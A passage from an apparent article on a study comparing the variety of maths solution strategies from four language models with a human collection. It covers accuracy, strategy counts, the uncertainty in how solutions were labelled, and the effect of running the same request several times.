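All four models answered 95% to 100% of the problems correctly when asked for a single solution. High accuracy did not mean that a model could produce the full range of known methods, even when asked for variety. The gap was largest in geometry. The study extends the evidence beyond small models, but it did not compare models before and after training, so it can't show whether training caused the gap.

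The human total is also a demanding standard because it combines the work of many people, while each model gave one response per problem. Together, the four models found 225 strategies, slightly more than the human total. Of these, 175 were in the human collection and 50 were valid strategies that were not.

The labels are uncertain here too. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model, assigned each solution to a strategy, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. People also checked a sample of the labels on which the models agreed, and chose the same strategy as the models 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues also had to decide how broad each strategy should be. For a problem about stacking coloured cubes, they treated generating functions, an algebraic technique for counting, as another form of splitting the count into cases.

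Repeating the request on 20 of the problems narrowed the gap. After three runs, Gemini had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems, up from 35 after one. Counting its other valid strategies, it had 54 in total, so it looks nearly as varied as the human solvers by number of strategies, even though it missed 29% of the ones they used.
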